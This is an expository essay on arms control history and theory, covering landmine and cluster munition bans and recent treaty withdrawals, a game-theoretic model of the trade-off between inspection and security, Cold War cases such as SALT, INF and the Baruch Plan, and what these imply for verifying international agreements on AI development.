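These figures are useful but rough. The researchers did the analysis at a two-day event in April 2026, and they count the SALT agreements as part of the growth in independent inspection, although Washington and Moscow checked those with their own satellites. The fall to zero could also be partly because treaties already covered the main weapons by 2000. An agreement can still work without formal oversight. Scharre and Lamberth count both the Geneva Protocol and the 1899 ban on expanding bullets as successes. These agreements probably worked because armies soon notice when an enemy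 uses gas or an illegal bullet against them, which is much easier than noticing a hidden laboratory.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

Antipersonnel mines are cheap, and they slow an invading army. A 1980 protocol to the CCW allowed their use but required armies to keep mines and civilians apart, for instance by marking and fencing minefields. Many armies ignored these rules. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, and they had killed thousands of civilians. Campaigners wanted a complete ban, but only 14 states supported one at a 1995 conference of the CCW, which works by consensus.

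Canada therefore took the issue elsewhere. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a finished treaty. Global Rift describes a coalition of small and middle powers that worked closely with campaign groups and avoided the UN's consensus-based bodies. In December 1997, 122 states signed the landmine ban. It entered into force in 1999, sooner after signing than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

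A similar coalition banned cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets over a wide area. Many bomblets fail to explode and later kill people who step on them or pick them up. The talks, known as the Oslo Process, began in 2007. Wan and colleagues identify four differences from the CCW: states committed to the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting, and included civil society groups. Ninety-four states signed the resulting convention in 2008, and 112 are now parties, according to The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* (2026).

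The United States, Russia and China did not join the landmine ban or the later cluster munitions treaty. President Bill Clinton was an early supporter of a landmine ban, but his government decided that it still needed mines to defend South Korea (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Russia has long argued that cluster munitions are lawful and that the harm comes from using them improperly.

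States that did join protected weapons they wanted to keep. The landmine treaty does not cover mines that target vehicles, even those with devices that kill anyone who tampers with them. The cluster treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one is heavy enough, aims at a single target and can destroy and deactivate itself. Australia made sure that the definition did not cover one of its artillery shells, which releases two anti-tank submunitions.

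Members have mostly complied with the treaty banning cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party since states adopted the treaty in 2008. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but none of them is a member.

The landmine ban may also have restrained some states outside it. Abramson notes that for years the United States produced no new antipersonnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. But it had no obligation to continue, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the geographic limits on using mines and let commanders decide when to use self-deactivating mines.

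### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first state to do so. The five departures from the landmine treaty began on 27 December, when the three Baltic states left together, according to MAG, a demining charity. Under the cluster convention, a departing state has to give a "full explanation" of its reasons, as Lex International (2024) notes, and the landmine treaty has the same requirement. The governments leaving the landmine treaty gave these reasons:

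- Estonia was brief. The notice in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025) cites "the deteriorated security situation".
- Latvia (2025) told the other parties that it had to balance the pursuit of ideals against an imminent threat to its national security.
- Lithuania made the most detailed military case. Its notice, in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025), argues that mines would restrict an invader's movement, strengthen deterrence and wear down enemy soldiers psychologically. It adds that Russia, which never joined, had used mines extensively in Ukraine, which had. Lithuania promised to mark its minefields and clear them after any war.
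- Finland referred to its defence needs and said that it wanted to bring mines back into its arsenal, according to the Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025).
- Poland condemned the aggressive actions of Russia and Belarus, both of which it borders, in the notice reproduced in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025).

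In its earlier notice of withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, recorded in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), the Lithuanian government says that it had never produced, stockpiled, transferred or used these weapons, and that it had signed hoping the rest of the region would follow. In 2008 it therefore gave up weapons it did not have, but by 2024 it thought they would play a critical role in its defence. The government also calculated that they would cut logistical burdens and costs by nearly half compared with standard ammunition, according to L24's *The government approves denunciation of the Convention on Cluster Munitions*.

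These governments' spending plans suggest that they are not just exaggerating the threat in their official notices. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

The withdrawals from the landmine treaty are probably the best evidence that stakes matter. The treaty's text and its lack of inspections stayed the same, but the states that left had come to think a Russian attack was more likely. That threat does not fully explain the withdrawals, however. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, and the Baltic states and Poland coordinated their exits, which made leaving politically easier for each of them.

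Ukraine could not leave, because neither treaty lets a state's withdrawal take effect while that state is at war. Instead, it announced that it was suspending the landmine treaty from 17 July 2025, and it has since used and produced mines. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. The rule on wartime withdrawal was meant to hold states to the ban when they are most tempted to break it. It may also have encouraged Ukraine's neighbours to leave while they were still at peace.

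### Does military value predict restraint?

Scharre and Lamberth's summary table records whether each limit worked, but it doesn't rate the weapon's military value. The table below repeats their outcomes for some of the main cases and adds a rough rating of military value, based mostly on what governments knew, planned or built before the limit was tested.

| Weapon and limit | Military value at the time | Restraint achieved |
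|---|---|---|
| Bullets that leave undetectable fragments, 1980 | Very low | Successful |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low, since dazzlers remained legal | Successful |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Moderate: they stop a person more reliably than ordinary bullets | Successful in war |
| Gas, 1899 | Unknown | Failed |
| Gas, 1925 | Moderate, but not decisive | Largely successful in the Second World War |
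| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low for the United States, high for the Soviet Union | Generally successful, with exceptions |
| Landmines, 1980 rules on use | High for many armies | Failed |
| Landmines, 1997 ban | Low for most members, high for some states outside | Generally successful, with exceptions |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Low for many members, high for some states outside | Generally successful, with exceptions |
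| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1907 to 1936 | High | Failed |
| Bombing of undefended cities, 1907 | Uncertain in 1907, high by the 1930s | Failed |
| US and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear arsenals, from 1972 | Very high | Successful in limiting numbers |

The attempts to limit low-value weapons all succeeded, and most of the failures involve weapons that armed forces prized. This supports the claim that states give up what they can do without. But the table includes only weapons that somebody tried to limit. Only six of those 44 attempts failed outright, but this doesn't show that states usually accept limits, because they never tried to restrict most of their weapons. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception. If governments rarely negotiate over their most useful weapons, the full record would support the claim more strongly than the table does.

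The ratings of value are a weaker point, because historians usually make them when they already know what happened. Scharre and Lamberth, for example, describe the bombing raids on cities as largely ineffective. By that measure, bombing was a low-value weapon that states failed to give up, which would count against the claim. But bombing fits the claim if its value is judged by what air planners expected and what Britain spent on bombers, because it was then a high-value weapon. This second measure is better, since governments can act only on what they believe at the time, but someone who wanted to defend the claim in every case could switch between the two.

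With gas, too, either use or restraint could be explained after the fact. Scharre and Lamberth explain the restraint of the 1940s by saying that gas would not have changed the outcome of battles. They also observe that even the threat of gas is valuable, because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. If armies had used gas widely in the Second World War, that observation could have explained why. The huge stockpiles suggest that governments did not think gas was useless.

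The legal form of a limit also affects the outcome. Landmines appear twice in the table, as a failure under the CCW in 1980 and a partial success under the Ottawa treaty in 1997. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that total bans work better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, because it is clear when a state has broken a ban. The landmine comparison is imperfect evidence for this, because the CCW needed the agreement of states that relied heavily on mines, while the Ottawa negotiators could go ahead without them.

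Fear of reprisal explains some cases that military value does not. Britain and Germany both had gas, and each expected the other to retaliate with it if it used gas first. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that unilateral restraint was rare. How much a state gives up by accepting a limit therefore depends on its enemy as well as on the weapon, because a weapon that is very effective against an opponent without it can be worth little against one that will retaliate in kind.

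The threat of this kind of reprisal mostly deters states from using a weapon. Britain and Germany did not have to trust each other not to use gas, because each kept a stockpile to retaliate with if the other did. A ban on possession is harder to sustain this way, because a state that obeys it no longer has the weapon to retaliate with.

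## Why inspection can prevent a deal both sides want

A state that gives up a weapon needs to find out quickly if its rival is cheating, and inspectors could tell it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspection ought therefore to make arms control common. Arming is expensive (the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016), and two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply if both held back. Neither would have to trust the other, because each could prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

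Coe and Vaynman argue that such deals are rare because of what they call the transparency-security trade-off. Inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an enemy. For example, someone who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Even a state that has none of the banned weapons may therefore refuse inspection.

### One state arms, the other watches

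In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states divide up a set of disputed issues over many rounds. State B can arm in secret, and state A tries to watch it. Each round goes as follows:

1. A either makes B a peaceful offer or takes a costly step against it, such as an attack or a military build-up of its own, which ends the game in conflict.
2. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to let inspectors in and whether to accept. A refusal also leads to conflict.
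3. If B accepts, it can spend k on arming in secret. The attempt succeeds with probability λ.
4. If the attempt succeeds, B reveals its new strength so that it can demand better offers. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ before the next round.

A can miss an attempt to arm, but it never gets a false alarm. Inspection raises τ, but it may also improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race.

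Without a deal, B arms, and A either accepts this or responds by using force or arming too. B keeps inspectors out even though A already knows B is arming, because inspectors would see other things that could help A in a conflict.

Under a deal, B promises not to arm and A offers it better terms in return. Whether B keeps the promise depends on three more quantities:

- S, the surplus from the deal, is what the two states together save by avoiding arming and conflict.
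- Δ, the prize from successful cheating, is how much better off B would be with its new weapons than if A caught and punished it.
- δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the states put on the next round compared with this one.

B will comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλΔ

The right-hand side is what B expects to gain by cheating. B gives up k now for a chance λ of winning the prize in the next round. The left-hand side is what B puts at risk. A can reward B's compliance with at most S, since anything more would leave A worse off than no deal would. B loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, which has probability λ, or if the attempt fails and A detects it, which has probability τ(1 − λ).

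A needs a better chance of detecting a violation when the prize is larger or when B could arm quickly. For example, A would have to watch an advanced nuclear state more closely to hold it to zero weapons than to a hundred, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power much more if it were supposed to have none.

Sometimes A can detect enough with its own satellites and spies (unilateral monitoring) for the two states to make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise, B has to open up to inspection. The more A learns from inspection, the better it would do in a conflict, and beyond some level of openness it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. B can foresee this and will refuse to open up that far, so the second condition for a deal is that A can detect enough without B reaching that level.

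The level of detection must therefore be high enough to deter B from cheating but low enough to keep A from exploiting what it sees. If no level meets both conditions, no deal can work. The same problem appears in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, where both states can arm and inspect, and a severe enough trade-off for either state prevents a deal.

### A worked example

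The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1 and S = 1. The condition becomes

0.18 + 0.72τ ≥ −0.1 + 0.18Δ

If the prize is 3, the right-hand side is 0.44, so τ must be at least 0.26/0.72, or about 36 percent. If the prize is 4.5, the right-hand side is 0.71 and τ must be at least 74 percent. If opening up enough to give A more than a 50 percent chance of detection would make B unsafe, only the deal with the smaller prize is possible. The last row of the table shows what happens if the prize stays at 3 but B can arm faster.

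| Prize (Δ) | Chance that arming succeeds in a round (λ) | Detection needed (τ) | Deal possible if more than 50% is unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 36% | Yes |
| 4.5 | 0.2 | 74% | No |
| 3 | 0.3 | 70% | No |

In the two failed cases, the states would still save a total of 1 if they could make the deal work. The example holds the surplus, S, at 1 in every case, but in the full model inspection can shrink it by giving A a better alternative to the deal.

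The model suggests another reason why states rarely limit their most useful weapons. Two rivals may each be willing to give up such a weapon if the other does too, but cheating would bring such a large advantage that they would need more inspection than either could safely allow.

### If inspectors learned nothing else

Coe and Vaynman also find that a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed nothing else of value. This holds however large the prize, and even if B could quickly build a decisive weapon and A could respond only slowly.

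Without a deal, B arms and A knows it. With a deal and perfect inspection, if B cheats and starts to arm, A finds out at once. A is then in the same position as it would have been without the deal, and both states have saved money until that point. If this is right, Gray was wrong to believe that hostility alone rules out arms control, because the deal never relies on B's good intentions.

For this result, Coe and Vaynman assume that rounds are short enough to make λ and k very small. Rounds in the worked example are longer, giving B a 20 percent chance of finishing its weapon before A can react, so even certain detection would support a prize of only about 5.6. If each round were a tenth as long, with λ = 0.02, k = 0.01 and δ = 0.99, certain detection would support a prize of about 50. The result therefore depends on how fast governments can respond as well as on what inspectors can see.

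### Iraq from 1990 to 2003

By 1996 Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and had suspended its programmes, though it planned to resume them once international sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing UN inspectors. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end the programmes Iraq had suspended.

The United States could not have relied on unilateral monitoring. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. US intelligence agencies later concluded that the programmes were continuing, but this was mostly an assumption. They didn't expect to find much direct evidence because Iraq was good at hiding it.

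Inspectors could have settled the question, but they would have needed access to Saddam's palaces and to the agency that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. On audiotapes captured after the invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

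Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were at sites connected with Saddam's security. This fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation better than a general bluff to deter Iran, which some scholars propose. Coe and Vaynman reject the bluffing theory, citing research by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for it.

It is less clear that there was a deal both sides wanted. Coe and Vaynman assume that Washington would have left Saddam in power if it had been sure he was disarmed. But it was already working to remove him and might have continued even then. Iraq's plan to restart its programmes also meant inspectors would have had to stay indefinitely.

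### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited large warships without inspections. The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Naval powers needed battleships, so low stakes do not explain why they agreed to limit warships but not armies or air forces.

Battleships, however, were very hard to hide. Shipyards took years to build one, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new battleship before long. Spies could miss smaller violations, such as the overweight Japanese and Italian cruisers that Downs and colleagues mention, but the Admiralty thought such violations mattered little.

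Armies and air forces were harder to monitor. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspection could have worked, because the Allies had used it to enforce limits on Germany after the First World War. But Britain would not accept inspectors on its territory. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and in 1933 the head of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British promise of help against a German attack, and inspections would have shown how little help Britain could give. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

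Coe and Vaynman found little evidence in the British and American records that governments chose to limit warships because the ships were offensive weapons. Each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

Governments could also have avoided the trade-off by banning all motor vehicles, civilian and military. They could have enforced the ban with spies alone, since nobody would have had to tell a military truck from a civilian one. But the ban would have deprived their economies of motor transport, a loss that the model leaves out.

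### The missile freeze and SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, under extensive inspection. The Soviet Union refused to allow inspectors. US officials did not really want inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about the design of American warheads.

Eight years later, the two governments signed SALT I, which did not provide for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which had improved enough for each side to check the other from space. The satellites could photograph missile silos but not reliably the missiles, so negotiators limited launchers instead.

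Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the same success differently. By 1962, US intelligence had identified the main Soviet space launch sites but could not easily tell the space programme from the missile programme, because both used the same rockets and launch pads. By 1971, the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had become larger and still used well-known launch sites above ground. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change had little to do with better satellites.

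These explanations are compatible, since a satellite is most useful when missiles and space rockets look different from above. Another, simpler explanation for the failure in 1964 is that the Soviet Union had fewer weapons at the time, and a freeze would have locked in its disadvantage. The comparison therefore can't show how much the improvement in monitoring mattered.

### The two rounds of INF talks

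The talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) are a better test, because the weapons stayed much the same while the inspection plan changed. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could lose track of them, especially at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused.

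US officials later turned against their own proposal because they realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar. Critics called the proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

One Soviet factory was a particular problem because it made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory's exit that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the canister. Inspectors could tell whether a banned missile was leaving but learned almost nothing else. Soviet officials later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than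 the two sides had agreed.

Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much they had to hide. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders outvoted him. They had concluded that inspections would embarrass the armed forces but would not change the balance of power much.

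In the 1987 INF Treaty, the two governments agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty allowed short-notice inspections, but only at certain sites, and inspectors monitored the exit of one factory in each country. Inspections were to end after a set period, which further limited what each side could learn. US officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. This fits the model, in which detection has to be good enough to deter cheating but doesn't have to be perfect.

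The scanner is good evidence for the trade-off because it reduced what inspectors could learn about other weapons while still letting them check the banned one. The change in Soviet thinking is harder to interpret because most of the secrets were the same as before, but leaders now thought revealing them was less dangerous. As with a state's stake, the argument is circular unless the evidence of how leaders judged the trade-off predates the deal.

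### How much inspection is enough

Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic disputes over verification result mostly from the trade-off. Without the trade-off, both governments could accept whatever inspections their most suspicious politicians wanted.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) gives a reason to doubt this, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither figure followed from the science. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and they treated any chance of this as a reason to reject the ban. The treaty governments signed later that year left out underground tests. Politicians who oppose a limit for other reasons can keep asking for more inspection,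 so a deal might fail even if inspectors learned nothing of value beyond whether a state was complying.

The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, which suggests that the trade-off is common in important rivalries. But we cannot infer from this figure how much of the spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented.

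### Technology with both civilian and military uses

Vaynman and Volpe try to predict how severe the trade-off will be from the characteristics of the technology that states want to limit. Almost every military technology also has civilian uses, but they argue that two features make some technologies much harder to control than others.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version into a weapon. If military and civilian versions look alike, a deal needs more inspection. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more inspectors will learn about other weapons and industries.

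Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, which gave them 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. The table shows the four combinations, with some of their examples.

| | Narrow range of uses | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites: few obstacles to a deal | Warships, aircraft, artillery: deals rely on spies and satellites, or on restricted inspections |
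| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: deals need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: a "dead zone" where deals almost always fail |

Inspection is easier to accept when a technology has few uses, as nuclear technology does. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would allow industrial espionage in the nuclear industry, but they raised no wider concerns about security. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

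Satellites provide stronger evidence because limits on them became harder to verify over time. In 1967, when governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit, US officials were confident that they could recognise an armed Soviet satellite without inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. By then both countries' armed forces also depended on satellites for many purposes, and the Reagan administration warned in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about them.

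Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Hostility between the superpowers does not fully explain these failures, since the same governments signed SALT II in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone, and it has no inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite historians who say the United States opposed routine inspections in 1991 mainly to protect its own biodefence programme, even though it had just learned how large the secret Soviet weapons programme was.

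Vaynman and Volpe's evidence supports their theory, but only five of their 29 cases fall in the dead zone, and they classified the technologies when they already knew which deals had failed. In a few other cases, such as early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, they could not separate the effect of the technology from other reasons for not making a deal.

### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because the difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in its code, and inspectors who could read that code might learn about many other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe expect these obstacles to remain even once governments understand better what AI can do. They suggest limiting what states do instead of which systems they possess, although violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

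They develop the argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because AI lacks the separate facilities that made nuclear inspections tolerable. Instead, they propose "AI cartels", in which leading states and companies would agree on standards that keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, such as running military systems on isolated networks with distinct hardware. Their precedent is missiles and space rockets, which came to look different through deliberate choices that had little to do with arms control.

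Such standards would help identify the military systems that a state declares. They would do less to catch a state that secretly runs military software on ordinary civilian machines, which is the kind of cheating that makes inspection necessary.

The 2023 findings are also hard to apply to AI. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, because states have little to gain by agreeing to limit them. But they describe AI as one of these enabling technologies, so their conclusion about AI extends the theory beyond the cases they tested.

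Their argument is also stronger for AI software than for frontier development. Daley points out that a training cluster with thousands of advanced chips is easier to find than a piece of code, because it is an industrial installation that needs power and cooling. But the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its compute and how a leading company organises its most valuable work.

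Daley concludes that any method of checking AI training must show whether a state is complying without exposing its other secrets. The INF scanner did this for missiles, but nobody has shown that it is possible for frontier training when the inspecting state is a determined adversary. Better technology could make governments less willing to allow inspection, because AI that is good at spotting a forbidden training run would also be good at extracting other information from the same records. A rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with more capable systems.

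A deal on frontier AI could also become harder to keep over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so the later one of them cheats, the faster it can advance. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less warning, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to at least one of the countries. The pause could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries could not sustain one at all if it cost twice as much.

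Gan's figures are based on assumed payoffs, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not a forecast of the date. The same mechanism appears in the last row of the worked example, where raising λ from 0.2 to 0.3 nearly doubled the detection needed and made the deal unsafe. Gan counts the resources monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes. Including the secrets would probably shorten the pause.

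Countries may be less tempted to cheat than these models assume. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would carry such high risks of war and loss of control that each country would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In its example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone is worth 2, a race between both is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. With these values, a country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than one in nine, so modest inspection might be enough. But if its leaders thought that racing alone was worth 12, they would want to cheat even if they were certain the other country would hold back, and only the risk of detection and punishment could stop them.

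## How relative position and political change open or close negotiations

Even if two rivals could perfectly verify each other's compliance, they would still have to agree on how much each gives up. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states nearly always have to bargain over which of several possible deals to adopt, and then keep the one they chose. Caring about the future makes a deal easier to keep but harder to reach.

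### Holding out for better terms

Patient states keep their promises more readily, as in Barrett's model, but they also bargain harder. Good terms that will last for decades are worth waiting for, and a government that values next year almost as much as this one loses little by waiting.

In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. State 1 would get x a year from the deal it prefers and y from the other, while state 2 would get 1 − x or 1 − y. Until one of them concedes, they pay yearly costs of c₁ and c₂ for having no agreement. Both discount the future at a yearly rate r, which is low when they are patient. If they don't settle at once, the average wait is

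(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

The wait gets longer as the states become more patient or the gap between the two deals widens, and shorter as disagreement does them more harm.

After they agree, either state can cheat and gain a per year for a time Δ before the other notices and ends cooperation for good. A state that gets z a year from the deal, and would pay c a year without it, will keep the deal if

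rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)]

The table uses Fearon's example, in which x = 1, y = 0 and both costs are 5. The last column also assumes that undetected cheating is worth 20 a year.

| Yearly discount rate | Average wait for a deal | Slowest detection that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 1.1 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 2.2 years |
| 5% | 2 years | 4.5 years |
| 2% | 5 years | 11 years |

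These waits are for the slowest kind of outcome in the model, which also allows quicker settlements. Fearon also assumes that only two deals are available. If states can split the difference, some models predict immediate agreement. Delay can return when neither state knows how badly the other needs a deal, because a state can hold out to show that it can manage without one. The state that loses less from having no agreement then tends to get its way.

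States have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect nobody could enforce. Most negotiations therefore take place between parties that think they can deal with cheating, and these talks tend to stall over terms. Someone who studied only negotiations would underestimate how often the fear of cheating prevents talks from starting.

Fearon tries to avoid this bias by looking at the whole US-Soviet arms race of the 1950s. Inspection was clearly an obstacle. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American diplomat that an inspector could no more resist spying than a mouse could resist cheese. But US officials also thought they would gain by waiting. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished".

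The political scientist Matthew Evangelista interprets the same period differently, concluding that most US officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. If he is right, they were not holding out for a better deal. The two readings are hard to tell apart, because a government waiting for better terms behaves much like one that wants no agreement. The Dulles memo supports Fearon's reading, but it records only one official's view.

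### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb. On 14 June its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and send inspectors to look for secret ones. Under the plan, no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the system was working.

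Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. In December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, where Moscow had a veto, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

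Both proposals aimed for a world without nuclear weapons, but each would have left the other side vulnerable during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

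The two countries would not have been equal at the end either. American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb, so if the agreement had collapsed, the United States would probably have rearmed first. A rule that treats two states identically can therefore preserve one state's lead. A country behind in AI could raise the same objection to a freeze proposed by the leader.

Fearon distinguishes ordinary bargaining over terms from cases where a state fears that its rival will later use an advantage gained from the deal against it. In those cases, the stronger state cannot credibly promise to hold back. This dispute was of the second kind, because Washington had no convincing way to promise that it would not exploit its monopoly while the controls were being built.

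However, it is hard to tell how much relative position contributed to the Baruch Plan's failure. Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in any case, and he had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. President Harry Truman told Baruch that the United States should not give up its weapon until it was sure that others could not arm. Historians still disagree about whether either government wanted the talks to succeed.

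### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion

By the mid-1960s both superpowers had large arsenals and a shared interest in keeping other countries from building their own. Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion, in which the leading powers agreed to restrict others while keeping their own weapons.

The treaty's definitions fit this description. A state counts as a nuclear power only if it exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other party must renounce nuclear weapons. In return, all parties promised to pursue disarmament talks in good faith, but the treaty sets no targets or deadlines for the nuclear powers.

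The United States and the Soviet Union worried about each other's allies as well as each other. The Soviet Union especially wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany. After the United States dropped a plan for a nuclear fleet shared with its NATO allies, the two governments were able to submit identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967. Both could also put pressure on their own allies. In the 1970s, the United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon nuclear weapons programmes.

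Collusion explains how two enemies could agree about the weapon they valued most. The treaty required neither to give anything up and left the balance between them unchanged, while protecting their lead over everyone else. The leading powers therefore had little at stake in the limit, despite the weapon's great value. The states that might otherwise have built a bomb gave up much more.

The theory works better for the two superpowers than for the nuclear powers as a group. France and China could have kept their arsenals as members, yet neither joined until 1992. The theory also leaves out what many other states wanted. Ireland began campaigning for such an agreement in 1958. A country without the bomb is safer if its neighbours don't have it either. India thought the bargain was discriminatory and never joined.

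### Three reasons to sign the ABM Treaty

The two superpowers did limit each other in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, partly because people in Washington supported it for incompatible reasons. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies three aims, each based on a different theory of why wars happen:

- Disarmament appeals to those who blame arms industries and the militarism they encourage.
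- Stability appeals to those who blame weapons that reward striking first. They want to limit those weapons in particular.
- Advantage appeals to those who blame aggressive states. They want to hold such states back while more peaceful ones stay ahead.

In March 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird proposed Safeguard, a missile defence system with twelve sites. He and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics would eventually produce a much better system than the Soviet Union could build. The State Department and the US arms control agency wanted to ban missile defences because they thought such systems would upset the nuclear balance.

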